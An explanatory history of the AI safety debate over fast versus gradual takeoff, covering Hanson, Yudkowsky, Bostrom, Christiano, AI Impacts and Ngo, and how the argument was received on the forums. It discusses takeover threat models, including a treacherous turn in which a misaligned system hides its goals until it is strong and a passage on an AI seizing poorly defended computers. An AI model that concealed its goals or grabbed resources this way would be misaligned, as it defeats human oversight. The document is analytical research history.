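# How slow takeoff became a working assumption among AI safety researchers, 2018–2022

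## What was assumed before 2018

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how abrupt it will be. In a fast takeoff, called "foom" in older debates, the world looks much as usual until very powerful AI arrives. In a gradual (or continuous) takeoff, slightly weaker AI with almost as much impact comes first.

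The speed of takeoff matters because it affects how researchers can test alignment methods, which aim to make an AI system try to do what its developers or users want. If takeoff is gradual, researchers can find out on weaker systems where these methods fail, but if it is fast, they may have to get the methods right before there is any comparable system to test them on.

The best-known writing on AI risk before 2018 leaned towards a fast takeoff, and by 2022 many safety researchers were planning for a gradual one. This was only partly a change of mind, because the gradual view had a serious defender as early as 2008, in the debate that made "foom" famous, and many researchers never gave up the fast view.

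### The 2008 debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

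Hanson began with the business plan of an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. The firm plans to use them to improve one another in private and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create rapidly improving tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough to make a tool effective. It also takes thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

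Yudkowsky expected an increase in AI capability that was both fast, taking weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and local, meaning that one system would outgrow everything around it. He thought this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI. He compared the process to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest each year collects money at a constant rate, y = mt, while someone who reinvests it gets exponential growth, dy/dt = my. In his view, human history had a weaker feedback loop, because people used knowledge to gain more knowledge while their brains stayed about the same. An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

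He did not think anyone could solve such equations to get a description of a real AI. He claimed only that an AI improving itself should either fizzle out or explode. Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, fizzled. He thought it unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed to keep progress at a pace humans would find comfortable. As evidence that returns had not run out by the human level, he pointed to evolution, which had no insight and still got from ape to human with a brain only three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He also saw room for sudden gains. For example, a slowly improving AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and get thousands of times more processing power.

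Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that equations with only two factors that speed each other up will go to infinity, but that in real economies dozens of factors evolve together and usually produce ordinary exponential growth. He said his main objection was to locality, the idea that one project could pull far ahead of the others, rather than to speed. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and trade parts, then the whole AI sector could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead.

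Hanson argued that for a single AI system to conquer the world, it would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled the system's effectiveness would improve it by a factor of a million, but he estimated that going from unimportant to world-conquering would take more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky disputed this estimate. He imagined that people would work for some years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, and then improve further.

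Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. Someone can hold odds like that and build a research programme around the danger without claiming that the sudden jump is certain.

Yudkowsky also replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outrun each other than that AIs together won't outrun humans. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on the same institutions as humans to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating people. This exchange matters for what came later because the two were already arguing about a danger that does not require a single runaway system.

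Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011. Hanson opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. In his summary, reproduced in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, he still thought it quite unlikely that one tiny team could find an architectural innovation good enough to let it take over the world in a few weeks.

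### Bostrom's formula

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fast picture its most careful statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted takeoffs by the clock. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He then offered a simple way to think about which to expect:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

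Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. Early on, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of it, and from then on optimization power grows as the system gets smarter.

Some invented numbers make the consequences plain. Say a system scores 100 on some scale of ability, its makers supply 10 units of effort a year, and recalcitrance is 1. The system gains 10 points a year and needs a decade to double. Now let the system do the work itself, supplying effort equal to its own score, and ignore the humans. It gains at a rate of 100 points a year to begin with. What happens next depends on the bottom of the fraction:

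| Recalcitrance as the system improves | Score after 6 months | Score after 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to the score | 150 | 192 |
| Stays at 1 | 165 | 250 |
| Falls in proportion as the score rises | 200 | 1,200 |

In the bottom row, the equation gives an infinite score at twelve months. A real system would run out of some physical resource first, but the row shows why Bostrom cared so much about whether recalcitrance would be low near the human level. The formula cannot establish how fast takeoff would be, because that depends on how hard the next improvement will be, and Hanson and Yudkowsky had already failed to agree on that. It also describes one system at a time, so it does not address whether rivals keep up, which was Hanson's main point.

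### "Slow" is not slow by the calendar

Bostrom's labels can mislead readers of the later dispute. When Paul Christiano, the researcher who became the chief spokesman for gradual takeoff, wrote about "slow takeoff" in 2018, he meant that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled over a one-year interval. Such a takeoff could still make the world unrecognisable in less than a decade, and much of it would count as moderate by Bostrom's definitions.

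Hanson thought the history of economic growth gave reason to watch for a transition within about a hundred years, after which the world economy would grow 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The transition itself would last several years. Yudkowsky, describing this view, assumed that the existing economy doubled about every sixteen years. At a hundred times that rate, it would double about every two months. Yudkowsky wrote that his own core argument did not require a one-week foom and would still hold if the foom lasted two years, which is close to the length of Hanson's transition.

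A gradual takeoff differs from a fast one mostly in what comes just before the most powerful systems. Researchers often describe this difference in terms of a discontinuity, a jump well above the previous trend. The research group AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Progress can therefore be very fast without a discontinuity, and a large discontinuity can occur in a slow-moving field.

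### What rested on the jump

Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified three places where the argument of *Superintelligence* needs a discontinuity. The book's conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely depends heavily on them. He also argued that the case for worrying about AI had shifted in emphasis since the book was published.

The book argues that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor or system to take control of the world. The system would have to be far stronger than the next best one, so the length of the takeoff matters as much as the size of the lead. If the front-runner is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, it is over before the runner-up has begun. If takeoff lasts ten years, both are going through it for almost the whole time, and the leader has to deal with rivals, customers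 and governments that also have strong AI.

The jump also underlies the claim that trial and error will not solve alignment. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they cannot if the first failure serious enough to teach them anything comes from a system too powerful to correct. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, described a more gradual alternative in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). If advanced systems spread through the economy gradually, he said, people should see milder versions of any basic safety problem before the extreme ones. Safety researchers call a visible, survivable failure of this kind a warning shot. Garfinkel added that a warning does not guarantee a solution, and gave climate change as an example.

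In a treacherous turn, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough. On this view, good behaviour in testing proves little, because a system with bad goals would behave well too. In a summary posted beneath Adamczewski's essay, a reader argued that a jump in capability matters here because, without one, less capable systems would presumably try to hide their goals and get caught. This seems to be the weakest of the three links. Capability could rise smoothly overall while skill at concealment arrived early, and then nobody would see the clumsy attempts. A gradual takeoff makes a treacherous turn less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

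The classic case relied heavily on a sudden jump in capabilities, but it is less clear whether its readers expected one. Another reader of Adamczewski's essay objected that many people moved by these arguments thought a discontinuity less than 50% likely and prepared for it anyway because the stakes were so high. Garfinkel's interviewers noted that very little had been written on existential accidents apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Those few texts could have set the terms for a small field without showing what its members privately expected.

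### The doubters, and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson was something of an insider. He held a research post at Bostrom's institute, and MIRI published his objections in a book. But he expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed software copies of individual human brains, and his version of gradual takeoff lost support as machine learning advanced much faster than brain copying. A later Astral Codex Ten post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side from him.

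Christiano's 2014 essay *Three Impacts of Machine Intelligence* forecast much faster economic growth, a steep fall in human wages, and a future no longer shaped by human values alone. None of this requires one system to seize control overnight. Adamczewski names Christiano and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, as the people who dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. In their version, AIs whose values differ from ours come to make most decisions, and what humans care about gradually stops mattering. Their argument compares AIs with people, whereas Yudkowsky had pressed Hanson in 2008 on how the best AI would compare with the second best.

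In October 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that became new evidence in the old debate about takeoff. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had beaten the best human players, and Meyer (2017), in *Google's New AlphaGo Breakthrough Could Take Algorithms Where No Humans Have Gone*, reported that the new program had beaten AlphaGo decisively. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without using human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips and replaced the two neural networks of the earlier design with one.

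Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had said that accumulated knowledge mattered more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero used a simpler architecture, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and played better as a result. Hanson had also expected progress to depend on components from a wide market of suppliers, but one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a system that needed few of them. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being out of human reach, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed game suited to self-play and that AlphaGo was not a general intelligence. He also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, and he concluded that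 reality was more extreme than his own views.

Hanson replied within days. He pointed out that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that beat humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another good one. For him, the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. Most software that does broad work, he argued, combines many tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than the architecture. He therefore thought one more tool was weak evidence either way, and he would look instead at the complexity of the most broadly capable systems.

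Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the narrow question of architecture against stored knowledge. Hanson's emphasis on content would not lead anyone to expect a program to improve when its makers remove the human expertise. The result is much weaker evidence about locality, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and a perfect simulator, so a program can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Almost nothing in an economy has these features. Hanson himself acknowledged that neither view could be easily and clearly proven wrong. MIRI (2017) linked to both men's posts in its November newsletter, and to a comment by Christiano, who set out his own case at length three months later.

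## The argument for slow takeoff published in February 2018

Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. He argued that AI would probably transform the economy over several years before anyone built a superintelligent system. The next day he posted a shorter version, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, on the forum LessWrong. At about the same time, Katja Grace covered similar ground in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.

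Christiano thought the two camps mostly agreed about superintelligent AI and disagreed about what would come before it. In the fast-takeoff view, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, and whoever builds AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage in a world that otherwise looks much like 2018. He did not think either scenario was strictly easier to handle. Since the real world would probably be messier than both, he had more faith in a plan that worked in several simple scenarios than in a separate plan for each.

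He also pointed out that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. This is true if "sooner" means longer before superintelligence arrives. In 2018, a believer in slow takeoff could still expect every stage to come at a later date than a believer in fast takeoff did.

### Two premises

The basic argument is short:

1. A slightly worse AGI is easier to build than AGI, so someone will probably build the worse one first.
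2. A slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact, with growth nearly as fast and military capabilities nearly as great.

If both premises are true, most of the upheaval comes before AGI. The first developer of AGI then faces rivals whose systems are already nearly as good, which makes it much harder to turn a lead into control of the world.

The premises don't specify how much time separates the events, only their order. The first premise would hold even if the slightly worse AGI existed for only one afternoon. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years, rather than months or decades. Much of his reasoning was about investment. He argued that if someone could raise the money to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that would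 only transform the world, because its owner would make enormous profits for six months.

AI Impacts gave a more general version of this argument, using guns. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500. Manufacturers will then accept costs up to nearly a hundred times higher to pass 500. The first buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed jumps while value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts said it did not know how well the evidence supported this theory. The theory also works only if manufacturers know about the threshold, since otherwise they would not spend money to reach it. Several arguments for a jump in AI involve a threshold that nobody has noticed.

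### The definition in numbers

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff calls for a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in T years, it grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 each year:

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% (roughly the current rate) |
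| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff therefore includes four years in which the world economy grows, on average, about six times as fast as usual, after which growth speeds up again.

The word "complete" in this definition means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this requirement, every takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles, unless output was shrinking beforehand.

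Some hypothetical growth rates illustrate the difference between slow and fast takeoff. If growth is 3%, 10%, 30% and 50% in successive years and then 100%, output rises by a factor of 2.2 over the first four years. That takeoff is slow, although it goes from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in about four years. If the first four rates are instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 50%, output rises by a factor of only 1.75, and the takeoff is fast, even though everyone has had two years to notice that something is happening.

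Christiano had in mind hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output. The simplest equation for it is dy/dt = ky², where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years and the next three take four, two and one, output grows sixteenfold in fifteen years, and the equation gives an infinite value after sixteen. The bottom row of the table for Bostrom's formula follows the same equation. So a runaway process can meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, provided it is smooth.

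Historical growth hasn't always followed this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for times when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a probable case around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC. Output seems not to have doubled in the preceding 24,000 years, though records that old are sparse. A second candidate, the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, narrowly failed the test. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline. One probable exception in such poor data is only weak evidence against the pattern.

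Other researchers later objected to measuring takeoff by output at all, and Christiano looked for a measure that people could observe earlier. In a later post on his forum page, *paulfchristiano's shortform*, he proposed asking how large AI's economic impact would be before it was powerful enough to double output every year. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems would be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then.

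### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Humans became vastly more capable within a few million years of splitting from the chimpanzee line, which is very quick by evolutionary standards. If a slightly worse AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, so the second premise fails and one more small improvement can have an enormous effect.

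Christiano replied that natural selection had not been selecting chimpanzees for the things humans are good at, such as technology, science and the accumulation of culture, because a chimpanzee's success in life hardly depends on them. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all of these, but selection would have done little to favour those changes. Selection does not act on the benefits a skill will bring many generations later, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though a group that does so gains enormously. Once such skills become advantageous, they can improve very fast, because the easy improvements have not yet been made.

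AI developers, on the other hand, want useful systems from the start. If some ability makes AI much more useful, they will try to build it in early, even if that means giving up speed or money, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Christiano therefore expected the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee to look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such a system would almost certainly give someone a decisive strategic advantage if it were introduced into the world of 2018.

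He added that the more plausible this story is to begin with, the less we can learn from the human case about intelligence in general. Suppose, for illustration, that the story has a 25% chance of being true, and that if it is true we should expect a human-style leap even if progress in intelligence is naturally smooth. Then the leap had at least a 25% chance of happening on the smooth view, so seeing it can at most quadruple the odds that intelligence naturally comes in jumps. Someone who began with a 10% belief in jumps should end no higher than about 31%. A reader who finds Christiano's story far-fetched would use a number much lower than 25% and get a much weaker limit.

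A reader of the forum version raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was roughly the same size as an average person's but who was far better at making technology. Christiano said his reply still applied but was weaker, because evolution had come closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees. He tried to gauge the gap using half-marathon times, where four standard deviations would be like making a car 50% faster. He then looked up how long successive 50% improvements in the land speed record had taken. They were much closer together than he had expected, and he admitted that the analogy now seemed to undermine his point.

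Richard Ngo (2020) found it disappointing that an argument as influential as Christiano's reply had received so little scrutiny, and he examined it more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He divided it into two questions, whether there are simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He gave 50% to the first and 30% to the second, but said that both were very hard to make precise.

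One commenter answered that there must have been simple changes, since humans did evolve. That seems right, at least by the standards of evolution, and it leaves most of the weight on whether AI developers would miss changes of the same kind. But Ngo's work on the first question is still useful, because it offers other explanations for the human leap. He thought chimpanzees had fairly good general cognitive skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, and seriously lacked cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gave three possible reasons, with very rough credences for which was the most important:

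| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful without human levels of the other skills | 40% | An ability can become valuable abruptly |
| Evolution did not select for it directly | 45% | Supports Christiano |
| Culture is too complex to acquire without human levels of the other skills | 15% | Progress can speed up once the prerequisites are there |

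The argument that culture became useful abruptly came from Lewis and Laland's simulation of how the accuracy of copying affects the build-up of culture. If each copying attempt succeeds with probability p, a chain of copies lasts for 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. That is ten attempts at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. The value of culture would therefore rise sharply in a species that slowly got better at copying, without any change in what evolution was selecting for.

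Ngo thought selection for language faced a real obstacle, because a speaker needs a listener and the listener needs some protection against being lied to. But altruism faces similar obstacles and has still evolved in animals, perhaps first toward relatives. He still considered Christiano's explanation the most likely, because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

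Ngo was more sceptical about whether developers would do better than evolution. He recalled that the AI field had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He also doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers can at least study humans for clues, but he noted that they had not yet learned much this way about how human intelligence works.

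Ngo thought machine learning made oversights more likely, because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design. Researchers do not understand the networks well, so they may have poor intuitions about what is missing. They may also know which ability they want but fail to train for it. His example was a developer who trains AI on the difficult tasks that are easiest to measure and hopes the skills carry over to others, as they did with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The developer would want a useful AI, but the training process, like evolution, would select for something else.

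Growing computing power could make a late discovery more abrupt. If insight and computing power are substitutes, steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas, but if they are complements, it amplifies the irregularity. For example, if performance is insight multiplied by computing power, doubling insight from 1 to 2 adds 10 points with 10 units of computing power and 1,000 points with 1,000 units. Ngo's best guess was that insight and computing power in AI had moved from being substitutes towards being complements, though he was very uncertain.

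Ngo also gave a reason to side with Christiano. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but people can do the tasks an AI can't. An AI with large gaps in its abilities can therefore still be very valuable, and its value can rise gradually as the gaps close, so there may be no stage at which a nearly complete AI is as useless to an employer as a chimpanzee would be.

Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and he shifted only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He also thought settling the question would change little in AI safety work, because even the takeoff Christiano predicted was much faster than the mainstream expected.

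The post *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different reason to distrust the analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad increase in what an AI can do. Each human brain starts learning almost from scratch, takes billions of learning steps in a lifetime, and dies before evolution takes its next step. Once people could build on what the previous generation had learned, a leap in human abilities was bound to follow. Developers don't train AI this way, so the post argues that the human leap is very poor evidence about AI training.

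Together these replies weaken the chimpanzee argument considerably, but they don't show that AI progress will be smooth. A fairly small evolutionary change still opened up a huge range of new abilities, as Yudkowsky insisted in his 2021 reply to Christiano, and evolution produced that change without foresight.

### The other arguments for a jump

Christiano argued against the view that AGI would depend on a secret ingredient, a key insight that turns weak AI into powerful AI. He wrote that this had not been common in the history of technology, and that earlier applications of AI, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples. He also rejected the idea that AGI might arrive as a side effect of other work, with nobody investing in the stages before it, because he expected people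 to see it coming and spend heavily.

A similar worry is that AI will become very powerful soon after it crosses the universality threshold, the point at which it can go on learning by itself until it reaches any level of ability. Christiano thought it was wrong to picture weak AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks to nothing, because designers who found universality useful would accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. Universality would then appear early, in systems that were still weak in other ways. He believed people could already build universal AIs in 2018, but only extremely slow ones. He said the reasoning was too complicated to give there and that his case didn't depend on it. Without that reasoning, his reply supports the view that universality would appear early in weak systems, but it doesn't establish how long such a system would stay weak once someone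 gave it far more computing power.

Christiano had the least to say about the claim that understanding comes suddenly. On this view, everything in the world is connected, so an AI might go from understanding very little to understanding almost everything, as a student does when a subject clicks. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it.

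He thought deployment was simpler. A company can copy finished software onto many machines at once, so AGI might spread across the world almost immediately. But if current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, there should be systems in between that deploy at intermediate speeds. AI Impacts compared this to a new audio player. Anyone can install it within minutes, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so nothing dramatic happens. Fast copying makes an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts couldn't see how it would create one.

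Christiano gave the same kind of answer on recursive self-improvement, which had been at the centre of the 2008 debate. He argued that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. AI Impacts added that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. But if Yudkowsky was right that a self-improving AI should either fizzle or explode, the mediocre stage could pass very quickly. Christiano's answer works only if that stage lasts long enough to matter, which doesn't follow from its coming first.

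One argument for fast takeoff is that a developer would go from no AGI to a vast workforce as soon as training ends, because training an AI takes much more computation than running it. If training uses a million times as much computation as running one copy for a day, the same computers can then run a million copies for a day. Christiano replied that someone else would already have trained a slightly worse model and could already be running many copies of it.

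Christiano also addressed the worry that removing the last human from a process could remove a bottleneck all at once. He thought that by the time of full automation the remaining humans would only be improving the output modestly, because if they were slowing everything down, the owners would already have had a strong reason to work around them.

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one. Seven independent routes to a jump, each with a 5% chance, would give about a 30% chance of at least one jump. Christiano considered and rejected this possibility because he thought each factor was just as consistent with continuous acceleration. That is a fair answer for deployment and automation, but it is less convincing for a secret ingredient or a sudden gain in understanding, where he mostly said he had seen no good reason to expect one.

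### Starting from the record of other technologies

AI Impacts first asked how often technologies of any kind jump ahead, and then whether AGI was likely to be different. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By that measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seemed rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five when it published the page, though it knew of several other likely cases and hadn't finished looking.

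It left out measures that had just moved from zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which this method would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change was unimportant. It also left out measures that nobody was trying to improve. This exclusion resembles Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, because a sudden change in something nobody was trying to improve is little evidence about things people are trying to improve.

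The rest of the page covers eleven reasons to expect a jump near AGI. It gives the argument for each, the counterarguments, and how convincing AI Impacts found it. For most of them, it also lists what would change AI Impacts' view. On the human leap, for instance, AI Impacts wanted to know whether individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, or whether most of the difference comes from sharing innovations across a population. It would find the feedback-loop argument more convincing if quantitative models of the relevant variables pointed to very fast growth.

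Several of the eleven arguments are missing from Christiano's list. One is that even the first version of a new technology may be far along on some important measure. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and no one had to build a tiny one first. AI Impacts replied that width was not what mattered about aeroplanes. It added that if AGI had a new ability that could revolutionise the economy, the change should also show up in older measures, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

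Another argument for a sudden jump concerns uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before anyone lets it on the road. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts thought that, by this reasoning, large jumps should happen whenever one kind of system replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are not. People can also use part of a new technology before the whole is ready, as drivers already do with computer navigation, although they can't use a computer's speed while still driving themselves.

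AI Impacts also listed AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned several games with the same system. It had not checked whether AlphaZero was a jump, or whether anyone had been working to improve the relevant measure beforehand. AI Impacts said it would think further jumps more likely if recent AI did contain a large jump on a measure people cared about. In that case, it would also suspect that the popular expectation of sudden progress was well founded, even though nobody had given a good explicit argument for it.

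Many of AI Impacts' counterarguments depend on the same base rate. AI Impacts reasoned that simple inventions, feedback loops and replacements of one system by another are all common, while large jumps are rare, so none of these can cause large jumps often. The eleven replies are therefore less independent than they look, and the record of past technologies is very important. Ngo questioned whether technology in general was the right comparison and suggested looking at fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

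Both texts addressed nuclear weapons as an exception. Christiano called them the biggest exception to his basic argument, and said he would be pretty persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in nuclear weapons. AI Impacts counted them as a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, but it called the matter an open question because many people who had thought about it disagreed. The claim that AGI can't come in useful low-quality versions directly contradicts Christiano's second premise, and AI Impacts said it did not understand the basis for that claim well enough to explain it. A participant in a later forum discussion recorded Christiano's odds as 70% for a slow takeoff and 30% for a fast one. In the forum version, Christiano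 wrote that he didn't yet understand the core intuitions behind fast takeoff, and suspected that they were missing from his list or that he had stated them badly. He told one reader that people seemed to have wildly different reasons for believing in fast takeoff, and that he had published partly hoping someone would write down the case for it in a way that made sense to him.

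## How the argument was received on the forums, 2018–2020

Most of the replies Christiano had asked for came as comments and short posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum opened eight months after his post.

### A forum in place of a journal

The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015 and served one school of alignment research, the theoretical approach that MIRI favoured. Raymond Arnold, one of the new site's developers, invited the first testers in July 2018. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explains that the developers also wanted to put researchers from other schools in touch with each other. Habryka (2018) opened the finished site on 29 October with *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, which described it as a hub for technical research that would also help new people get started.

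Only members could post on the Alignment Forum. It launched with between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at places like DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Bostrom's institute, and its developers expected the number to grow slowly. Everyone else took part through LessWrong, which automatically copied every Alignment Forum post and comment. Members could promote good work by outsiders from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. By the forum's third birthday, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

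The forum's developers wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that a forum offered faster and fuller peer review. This helps explain how an informal blog post became a reference text. Researchers who wanted to argue about takeoff linked to Christiano's post and answered it without waiting for a formal version. Ngo, for instance, published *Continuing the takeoffs debate* on the Alignment Forum. But review on a forum depends on who chooses to comment, so a text can become the standard citation without any expert on the other side having examined it.

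Takeoff was also a side interest for many members. Before the launch, 34 of the people invited to the test version rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 to 5. New theoretical research averaged 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Informal discussion of core background questions about advanced AI averaged 3.3, and ordinary forecasting averaged 2.2, equivalent to roughly one post every three or four months.

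### First reactions

In an archived copy of LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* page, Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* has 97 points from readers' votes and 66 comments, while Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero has 98 points and 17 comments. Readers apparently liked the two about equally but discussed Christiano's much more.

Some forum readers changed their minds. One moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of Christiano's section on chimpanzees. This reader had never noticed how little evolution had selected chimpanzees for general intelligence, and had thought slow takeoff was a view held by people who underestimated what AI could become. Another had usually heard the view together with a vague suggestion that existing institutions would cope. Christiano's version was as dramatic as the takeoff these readers already expected, so it removed a reason for rejecting gradual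 takeoff that had little to do with the evidence.

Another reader moved the other way. They already knew Christiano's opinion, had expected a post with so much work behind it to be more convincing, and noticed good arguments for a fast takeoff while reading it. It is reasonable to lower your confidence in a view when its defence is weaker than you expected, even if the defence has some merit. Christiano agreed, and wrote that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments.

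He also separated his case from Hanson's. He considered Hanson a central example of a believer in slow takeoff, but he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that things are messy and have lots of parts, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. A reader who had found Hanson's side of the 2008 debate less convincing preferred this version. One advantage was that results like AlphaGo Zero, which were awkward for Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content, did not directly count against it.

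### The vote on the posts of 2018

LessWrong later asked its established users to judge which posts from 2018 had held up. Christiano's post came fourth out of 75, and third among the 20 about AI, in the results published in early 2020 as *2018 Review*.

Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and the typical post got votes from 17 people. The organisers estimated that two or three voters with moderately strong opinions could move a post about ten places, though they thought the very top of the list was fairly safe. The voting also had two technical mistakes, which they believed had small effects. The ranking therefore shows little more about the post's popularity than that a few dozen people thought highly of it.

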